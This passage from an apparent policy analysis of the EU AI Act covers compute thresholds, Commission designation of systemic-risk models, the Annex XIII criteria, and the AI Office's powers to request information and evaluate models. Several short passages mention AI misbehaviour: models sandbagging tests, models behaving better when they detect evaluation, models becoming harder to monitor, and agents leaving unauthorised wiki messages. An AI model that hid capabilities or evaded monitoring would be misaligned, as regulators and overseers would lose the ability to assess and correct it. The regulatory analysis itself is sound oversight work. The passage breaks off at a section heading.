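The opposite problem is that the threshold covers more and more ordinary models as training budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its central scenario, that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold each year, or about tenfold every 18 months, while a fixed threshold stays where it is. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, with 61 models in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive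 one, but even 61 is a large number for a threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

Epoch AI's count of 12 developers falls within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters assumed, though some of the 12 may not sell in the EU. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the drafters warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise it, give companies a fast way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than compute, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

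The Commission can do much of this. Article 51(3) requires it to change the threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, an EU rule that the Commission adopts but Parliament or the Council can block. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and promised to keep looking for alternatives. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since worked on the subject and published six reports with implications for how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

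Training compute is still hard to replace as an initial criterion because a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and without having to agree with the Commission on what a benchmark measures. It makes more sense as a trigger for notification than as a final judgment on risk, and the Act uses it in roughly that way.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the US models Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would still exceed it by Epoch AI's estimates, but none of the Chinese models on Epoch AI's list would. The Commission would have fewer ordinary models to deal with, but it would have to rely more on its own decisions to classify capable Chinese models as posing systemic risk.

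## Designation by decision of the Commission

The Commission can decide on its own to designate a model as posing systemic risk. It can do so if the developer failed to notify it of the model, or if a model trained with less computation than the threshold still matches the leading ones in what it can do or how much impact it has. The rules on the Commission's Article 52 page have applied since August 2025, so the Commission could designate models a year before it could enforce the duties that follow from designation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have designated any.

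### Two powers to designate

Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model if it learns that the model presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified it. Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe without notifying the Commission. The model already has systemic-risk status because its training compute exceeds the threshold, so a designation mainly records that status. The Commission might learn of the model from the company's technical report or from an employee. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

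Under Article 52(4) of the Act, the Commission may designate a model that the compute threshold has not already placed in the systemic-risk category. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission does not expect providers below the compute threshold to notify it, so a company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model has usually done nothing wrong by not notifying it.

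If the Commission designates a model under Article 52(1) because the company failed to notify it, the duties apply retroactively and the company may face a fine. A designation under Article 52(4) creates duties only from the date of the decision. Article 52 also expressly lets a company designated under paragraph 4 request a reassessment later, but gives no such right to one designated under paragraph 1.

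The Commission's powers under Articles 52(1) and 52(4) overlap slightly. Article 52(1) covers any model "presenting systemic risks", so the Commission could try to use it against a very capable model below the compute threshold. That would be hard to reconcile with its advice that companies need not notify it of models below the threshold. Designation under Article 52(4) would have the same result without implying that the company had done anything wrong.

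### Whether a large user base is enough

Article 51(1)(b), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires a model to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) mentions only capabilities, so it gives no level of impact to compare against. The European Commission's Recital 111 page suggests that lawmakers wanted reach to count on its own, because the recital says a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. The Act's definition of systemic risk is narrower and covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

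The difference determines what happens to a very popular model of ordinary ability. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the law allows the Commission to consider reach and that wide use creates its own risks. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view or American cultural norms has little effect on any one user, but may have a significant effect across millions. They expect this to be less severe than the dangers of frontier capabilities, but think it is almost certainly happening already.

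The systemic-risk duties are only partly suited to addressing political bias. Protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing to reduce it, though a company could add tests for bias to its risk assessment. Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that a criterion based solely on reach would burden more companies and might distract from the most dangerous models.

A designation based only on the number of users would therefore be legally weak, because a recital cannot widen a definition in the Act's articles. Reach is more useful to the Commission as supporting evidence about a model whose capabilities are already close to the frontier.

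### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. The Act calls for an overall assessment but doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. In the table, an outsider is anyone without access to the internal records of the developer or its distributors.

| Criterion | What would show it | Can an outsider obtain it? |
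|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The model's files or technical report | Yes for open weights; otherwise only if the developer discloses it |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Token counts and records of the data | Only if the developer discloses it |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Training logs, chip records and bills | Usually only as an estimate |
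| (d) Types of input and output | Documentation, or simply using the model | Yes |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Test results | Mostly, given access to the model |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Customer accounts at the developer and at other companies that offer the model | No, unless those companies disclose it |
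| (g) Number of registered end-users | User accounts | No, unless the companies disclose it |

The first three criteria describe the scale of training. Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, but Annex XIII does not specify whether to count all of them or only the active ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two counts differ more than thirtyfold. Nobody can tell from the weights how much text a model was trained on, and there is no agreed measure of that text's quality. The Commission can ask most providers for technical documentation, but developers of open-source models outside the systemic-risk category don't have to prepare any, so the records it wants may not exist.

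Criterion (c) lets the Commission estimate compute from training cost, time or energy use when the developer has not published a figure. These estimates are better for identifying a very large training run than for distinguishing 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Criterion (d) is the easiest to check because users can see whether a model accepts images or produces speech. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. A model that can also read and write DNA or protein sequences might deserve attention even if its general test scores are modest, though one that does nothing else may not be general-purpose. The criterion also refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type of input and output, but the Commission has not yet set them.

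### Testing capabilities from outside

Criterion (e) will probably matter most for a model below the compute threshold, because it is the only criterion that directly concerns what the model can do. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method that an outsider could use. Hobbhahn has since joined the scientific panel.

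A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, and the method relies on this. Earlier research found that three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in language models' benchmark results. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find such factors and decide how much weight to give each test. The tester runs a new model on the tests, combines its weighted scores and compares the total with that of a reference model. If the total is at least as high, the new model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

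The six proposed tests cover general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics, programming, repairing real software and building machine-learning systems. A worked example applies the first four to more than 30 models. If a model does badly on individual tests, a tester could save effort by ruling it out without running the rest.

The choice of reference model largely determines the result. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example but leave the choice to the enforcement authority. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now far behind the leading models, so using it as the reference today would cover many models that are also far behind. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the reference model every six months.

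A high general score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous in a particular way. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that an assessor would learn little about biological capabilities from coding tests. A developer might also train its model to underperform on well-known tests to avoid the duties that follow designation. Private tests would make this harder, and if the model's weights are open, the developer cannot control who runs such tests on it.

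According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. A company that sells access to a closed model can restrict the tools in its own products, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can connect it to a web browser or a hacking toolkit. For an open-weight model, the Commission would therefore have to consider what the model could do with tools that the developer never supplied.

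### Counting business users

A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. This is only one criterion, so reaching the threshold doesn't automatically mean that the model poses systemic risk, and the Commission still has to consider the other criteria.

It is also unclear which users count. The presumption applies once a model "has been made available to" 10,000 registered business users, but Annex XIII does not say with whom they must be registered. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 European business customers adds an open model to the hundred models it already offers. On a literal reading, the model has been made available to all 50,000 customers, even if only 30 ever select it. Nearly every model in a large cloud company's catalogue would then reach 10,000.

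Counting actual users makes more sense. Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. The companies that run the model for users, whether the developer or someone else, usually have these figures already and could report them for each model, and the Commission could add them up. Someone who uses the same model through two services might be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

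They reject figures that outsiders can easily find, such as downloads, likes, online mentions and search traffic, because these show that a model is popular but not how many people in the EU use it, and some are easy to inflate. Surveys don't work well either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT without knowing which model answers them.

API customers are a further difficulty, because a single customer may be a software company whose product has a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose collecting figures from such companies as well. But they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports, and their plan would involve hundreds of companies. The plan would also cover businesses that run a model privately for many employees, but not individuals who run one only for themselves.

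Röttger and colleagues suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. That threshold isn't directly comparable with the legal presumption's 10,000 businesses, since one business may have thousands of employees. But 10,000 small firms with a few users each would satisfy the presumption while falling far short of millions of users.

### A Chinese open-weight model as an example

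Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a language model under a permissive licence. The model has 300 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. It handles text and code and can operate software tools. The developer has no office or customers in Europe.

In one version of the case, only 200 European businesses use the model, through a few cloud companies. The compute figure is only weak evidence against designation, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a similar amount of compute and rivals leading closed models on some tests. The types of input and output are ordinary, and neither user criterion supports designation. The decision therefore depends on criterion (e). If independent tests show that the model finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best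 closed models do, the Commission has a good case for designating it. The small number of European customers would be a poor defence, since an attacker needs only one copy. If the model is well behind the leaders on every test, the Commission has essentially no case.

In the other version, the model is the same but 15,000 European businesses have registered with cloud companies to use it. The law therefore presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market. The developer could probably try to rebut this, for instance by showing that most of these businesses used the model only once. But it may not have the figures, because the accounts belong to the cloud companies.

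The extra users make little difference if the model is clearly at the frontier, because the Commission could designate it anyway. If the model is far behind, the Commission would have to rely on reach alone, which has the legal weakness already described. The extra users matter most when the model falls between these two cases. For example, it might match the leaders at coding and computer use but trail them in science, and experts might disagree about whether its capabilities are equivalent overall. If that model had 15,000 business users, the Commission could reasonably decide to designate it. The developer would then lose its open-source exemptions and take on the systemic-risk duties.

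### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can draw the Commission's attention to a model by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. It may do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification. Article 52(4), however, mentions only alerts about concrete risks as a basis for designation. This probably has little practical effect, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

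*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Its members may start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. If three members request it, the chair can have a hearing arranged to gather evidence from companies and others. The expert leading the work can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of the panel supports this. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

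An alert must identify a contact for the provider and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 on a panel of 60. The panel then sends the alert and its evidence through a secure online system. The Commission does not have to agree with the panel or designate the model.

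Pay is one practical obstacle, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. Open models are easier for the panel to examine. Its members could download the Hangzhou model and test it themselves, whereas for a closed American model they depend on whatever access the company or the Commission provides.

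### The developer's right to be heard

Article 52 does not describe how the Commission must hear a developer before designating its model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers only evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines, so a company facing designation cannot rely on it. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, a company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing and can ask for access to the file.

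The developer in Hangzhou can, however, rely on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which belongs to "every person", including companies, regardless of nationality. An EU institution must give a person the chance to be heard before it takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. Designation is clearly such a measure, since it is a decision about one company's model and creates expensive duties. The institution must also give reasons for its decision and allow the person access to their file, subject to confidentiality. The EU courts treat the right to be heard as a general principle that applies even when a particular law doesn't mention it.

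The Commission should tell the developer which criteria it is relying on and what evidence it has. It should then allow a reasonable time to reply, and the developer could use its reply to submit its own benchmark results or those of an institute in its home country. The Commission should address the developer's main arguments in its decision. It already follows similar steps when a company disputes classification based on compute, and it would struggle to justify giving less protection to a company that had no reason to expect a decision.

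No rule sets a minimum number of days for the developer's reply, and the developer may not see everything behind a qualified alert. In fine proceedings, access to the file excludes the scientific panel's internal documents, and the Commission would probably also withhold them when designating a model. But it would have to disclose at least the substance of the panel's concerns, because a developer cannot answer evidence it doesn't know about. If the Commission denied the developer a proper hearing, a court could annul the designation, at least if a proper hearing would have allowed the developer to defend itself better.

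### Asking for a reassessment

Once the Commission has designated a model under Article 52(4), the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

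The most convincing new reason for removing a designation would usually be that other models have surpassed the designated one. A model that matched the leaders in January may be clearly behind them by July, and an ordinary benchmark could show this. A large fall in the number of European users could also help if the Commission had based the designation on the model's reach. Better safeguards probably wouldn't help, because in the Commission's view they reduce a model's risks without generally removing its status.

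It is harder to say whether a new test by a home-country institute counts as a new reason. If the institute finds in April that the model was never as capable as the Commission believed, the finding is new, but it describes something that was already true when the Commission designated the model. The Commission could say that the developer should have made this argument before the designation. The developer could reply that the wording requires new reasons, and that a better test provides one.

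The six-month wait is also too long for a status based on user numbers. Röttger and colleagues think such a status would need regular reassessment, perhaps monthly, because models can gain and lose users quickly. A developer whose European customers leave in the first month after designation would have to keep meeting the duties for at least five more months.

### No known designations and no public list

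*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, MLex, February 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" several sets of rules, including the criteria for designating models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) added that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026. A review of the compute threshold was among the priorities.

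The Commission can still designate a model, because Annex XIII is already law. But in its first designation, it may have to settle basic questions, such as which reference model to use and how to count business users. A company that disagreed with the answers would have more to challenge than if the Commission had already set them out in general rules.

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any major news organisation appears to have reported a designation under either power. In October, Euronews described the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, but those cases do not concern designation. There is no sign of a qualified alert either. The Commission's page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and self-improving AI systems, but no alert. An alert could still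 have been issued, because the panel's rules do not expressly require alerts to be published.

The Commission has not designated any models, partly because the largest American models exceed the compute threshold and so have systemic-risk status without a designation. It mainly needs the Annex XIII criteria for capable models trained with less computation. Several of the leading examples are Chinese, so the first model it designates under those criteria may well be Chinese.

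The missing public list is harder to explain. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk, including those classified by compute, but sets no deadline. No such list appears to exist. The AI Office evidently has some idea which models belong on it because, according to Mätzler, it sent extra questions in August to the providers concerned about the systemic-risk duties. Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model's training details, but would rarely justify withholding the name of a model already on sale.

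Companies that modify other developers' models have a practical need for the list. A company that retrains a model beyond a certain limit becomes a provider. If it cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the limit depends on whether that model poses systemic risk, and is a hundred times lower if it does not. Without a list, the company may not know which limit applies.

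## How the Commission gathers evidence about a model

Most of what the Commission knows about a model comes from the company that built it. If that is not enough, the Commission can demand more information under Article 91 of the Act and examine the model itself under Article 92. It has sent dozens of requests for information since August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has formally evaluated a model.

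### Reports from the companies

A company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice sends the AI Office two main documents. One is its safety framework, due within five business days after the company confirms it. The other is a report on each model with systemic risk, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company that needs more time for the report can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

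The model report describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes reports from outside evaluators. The Code requires a company to use such evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

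The Office therefore sees much more than the public does, but the company still chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these reports contain value judgements that look like technical results. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refuses a dangerous task, a tester can't tell whether the model could have completed it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes in its published report, which is the cautious choice because it may overstate how dangerous the model is.

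Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails 30 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 70%. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 20% for the same behaviour, and an official who compared only the two scores would think that company's model was much safer.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which companies make such choices, so that every company has to explain them under the same headings. This would make reports easier to compare, but the Office would still need the company's test records, or tests of its own, to check whether the model completed only 20 tasks.

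Companies also have to report serious incidents. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

The Office depends on companies to meet these deadlines, and outsiders can rarely check whether they do. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had left messages on a wiki in Graz, Austria. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, so the report may have been late.

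Information about incidents can also come from outsiders. On 11 September, researchers published an account of the RubyGems incident in May, according to Cornelißen.

### Which developers have signed the Code

Most of the large American developers have signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were listed as signatories to the whole Code when the Commission published its list in August 2025. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must give the Office the same framework and model reports as the others but show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

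There was no Chinese developer on that list. The position in late 2026 is less certain, because the Commission adds companies as they sign.

A Chinese developer that has not signed the Code has no agreed format or schedule for showing that it meets the systemic-risk duties. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

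### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies. It might ask for the full transcripts behind a test score, or how many employees can copy a model's weights. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, specify the information and set a deadline. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it, and can be fined if the answer is misleading.

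The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission sent one set of questions, on safety and security, to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

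The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Other accounts are less precise about the numbers. Cornelißen puts the total for the August requests at "more than 30", and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to dozens of companies and links the requests to the summer's incidents. The accounts are consistent if more than 30 companies received copyright questions and a smaller group, probably overlapping with them, received safety questions. The larger figure alone could give the impression that the Commission was examining the safety of 30 frontier developers, more than are thought to exist.

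Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same phrase for requests that a company can ignore without a penalty, unlike formal decisions. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, but the Commission seems to work in similar steps. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer receives another request and may be fined if it ignores that one too.

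### The requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers

It is harder to establish when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. Virkkunen said in August that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In September, Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both companies but did not say whether either had received a request.

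On 9 October, a German news report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests. Bloomberg's sources also date the requests to October (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office had found these insufficient.

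The Office most likely relied on informal contact with the two companies in August and sent them formal requests in late September or early October. However, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which would normally include OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies may therefore have received general questions in August and questions about the incidents later.

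The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra. Uuk describes these as additional questions, but they overlap with what Bloomberg's sources say about the October requests. Uuk may be describing a further round of questions or giving a fuller account of the same letters. The Commission had replies from both companies by 4 December.

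Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She did not name them, and no Chinese developer is known to have publicly confirmed receiving one. It is unclear whether the requests covered safety or only copyright.

### When the Commission can test a model

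Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

For a compliance check, the Office has to request information before it evaluates a model. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic gave voluntarily were not replies to Article 91 requests, so the Office probably could not have used gaps in them to justify an evaluation. It now has formal replies, and can justify an evaluation if those also leave important questions open.

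The Office can investigate systemic risk without first requesting documents. This is useful if the scientific panel warns that a model already on sale is helping people attack hospitals, because a document request could take weeks.

In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board advises but has no veto. It met on 18 November and will probably meet next in early March, according to Uuk, but Article 92 doesn't say the Office must wait for a meeting. Uuk's summary of the November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no proposed evaluation.

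It is less clear whether the Office can use Article 92 to find out if a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. A model above the compute threshold is the easy case because it is already in that category, and the Office can rely on both grounds for using the article.

The Hangzhou model from the earlier example is a harder case because it is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it. The Commission could argue that any model with high-impact capabilities already has systemic-risk status under Article 51, and that it has to test this model to find out whether the model has those capabilities. The developer would reply that the Commission was assuming what it wanted to prove.

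The compliance ground applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, but it is poorly suited to gathering evidence of systemic risk. If a model has no systemic-risk status and its weights are open, its developer needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Office might test whether the model reproduces whole novels, since this could reveal a copyright problem, but testing whether it can design a nerve agent would have nothing to do with those requirements.

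The Commission's power to demand access to a model not yet classified as posing systemic risk is doubtful, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities. But it can still buy ordinary access or download published weights, as anyone can, and use the results to designate the model under Annex XIII. After designation, it could demand much deeper access under Article 92. The main gap concerns closed models trained with little compute, which the Commission could test before designation only through the access available to paying customers.

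### What access the Commission can demand

In its July 2026 rules on evaluations, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission set out access far beyond what a customer gets. It can include:

- the model through an API or through the company's internal systems;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it.

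Access to a model's internal activity matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and evaluators can't easily tell from its answers alone whether it has. With access, they can look for activity that suggests the model has recognised the test, suppress that activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Developers often keep a version of a model that has had little or no safety training and answers questions that the public version refuses. If employees can use that version, the Commission can ask for access to it. Evaluators would then not have to guess whether the public version's refusals hide a dangerous ability.

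The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission may specify a minimum speed and capacity. These can determine whether a test is practical. Suppose evaluators give an AI agent 500 tasks and run each one 20 times, and each run takes an hour. The test would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on an account that allows 10 runs at once, but only 20 hours on one that allows 500.

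The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. It could also see which risks worried the Commission before being told. But the same logs help the company detect theft and intrusion, which the Act requires it to guard against. The rules therefore allow the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

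The access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify in a decision which components it wants, on what conditions and by when. A company could reasonably object to handing over its weights for a test that works equally well through an API. Giving the Commission a copy of the weights would also increase the risk of theft. The Commission could reduce that risk by testing on the company's own servers, but it would then have to trust machines that the company controls, and the company's home government might restrict such access.

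The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. It can evaluate a model first and decide afterwards whether there is a case against the company.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through a public call, from a standing list compiled from such a call, or through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably fastest.

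To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with the developer. It also considers the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months, including those with other developers, and the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. The expert must declare any interests, protect confidential information and have proper security procedures.

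The Commission has to consider an expert's recent contract with a developer, but such a contract doesn't automatically exclude the expert. A stricter rule would have been difficult to apply because few groups have tested frontier models in depth, and most of them learned how under agreements with the companies that build them. The Commission may sometimes have to choose between an experienced evaluator with industry ties and a more independent one who has never tested a model of that size.

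The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A company therefore could not delay an evaluation for long just by objecting that an academic had once criticised it.

### Closed and open models

The Commission needs these powers mainly for closed models. If a developer has published a model's weights, the AI Office can do much of the same work without asking anyone. The table compares a closed American model with an open-weight Chinese one.

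| What evaluators want | Closed American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Any customer can get them, subject to the company's filters | Anyone who runs the model can get them |
| A version that does not refuse | The company has to provide it | Evaluators can usually make one by further training |
| Weights and internal activity | The company has to give access | Public |
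| Tests that the developer can't observe | The company has to switch off logging | Evaluators run the model on their own machines |
| Training data and compute records | The company has to provide them | The company has to provide them |
| Unreleased models and internal safety practices | The company has to give access | The company has to give access |

The Commission's access to a model depends on whether the developer has released its weights, not on the developer's nationality. The Commission could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but it would need ByteDance's cooperation to examine the main Doubao models because their weights are not public.

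Testing an open model still takes a lot of hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte chips. The Office could rent that many chips from a cloud company, but it would need more to run thousands of tests in parallel, and even more to retrain the model.

Evaluators who work without the developer may also get weaker results from a model than the developer could, because they don't know which instructions and tools suit it best. A good result shows that the model has an ability, but a poor one is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, especially if the evaluators had only a few days.

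Open weights also lack most of the information the Commission needs to assess the company itself. They don't show who tested the model before release or whether the company ignored a warning. The Commission has to request this information under Article 91, and a small developer in China with no business in Europe may not answer.

### Whether the AI Office has the capacity

The unit that will do this work had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, presumably the same one. If the 36 were split equally among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list, three people would have to read each developer's reports, answer its lawyers, investigate its incidents and test its models.

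Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission was also facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. Verifying a single compute figure could mean going through months of records from tens of thousands of chips, which helps explain why the Office has mostly relied on what companies tell it.

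The Office has some outside help. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, would be its lead scientific adviser. His tasks include supporting model testing and evaluation. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, most of it on particular risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can build and run tests, but the Office still needs staff who can judge whether the results are convincing.

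The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may be further along. By 10 September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Cyber offence is among the Code's specified risks, so the results could be useful to the AI Office. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office and has no powers under Article 92. It presumably got access by agreement with the companies, so they could set the terms.

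### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office is also looking at a more continuous form of testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would, and assess systemic risks over an extended period.

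An ordinary evaluation can establish what a model can do at one point in time, but the evaluators may never learn that the company has been using a more capable version internally. Evaluators embedded in the company could see that version, read the incident records and ask the engineers why they had dismissed a warning. But embedded evaluators might also grow too close to the staff they work with, so the Office suggests rotating them as one possible safeguard.

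The Office is still asking what qualifications evaluators need and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks whether access should be continuous or periodic, who should settle disputes about an assessment's scope, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact a report. It will choose participants based on written proposals.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The Commission can already demand employee-level access for a specific evaluation, but neither Article 92 nor the July 2026 rules expressly allow it to station people at a company indefinitely. For now, it would probably need the company's agreement to do that.

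### No published findings so far

The AI Office does not appear to have published results from evaluating any named model. The Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, which suggests that it has not formally evaluated their models in connection with the summer's incidents. It has made no comparable statement about other developers, so it could have begun evaluating their models without announcing it. ENISA's results, if it has any, do not seem to be public either.

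Article 92 does not require the Office to publish what it finds. Outsiders might therefore first see the Commission's test results in a decision to designate a model or fine its developer, and the Commission would have to leave trade secrets out of that decision.

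## Why the Commission and a home-country institute can reach different results

Government institutes outside the EU have already published test results for several named models, so a home-country institute may report on a model long before the Commission decides anything about it. The two can disagree because they tested the model differently. Even when all their scores match, they can reach different conclusions because they are answering different questions.

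### What each body has to decide

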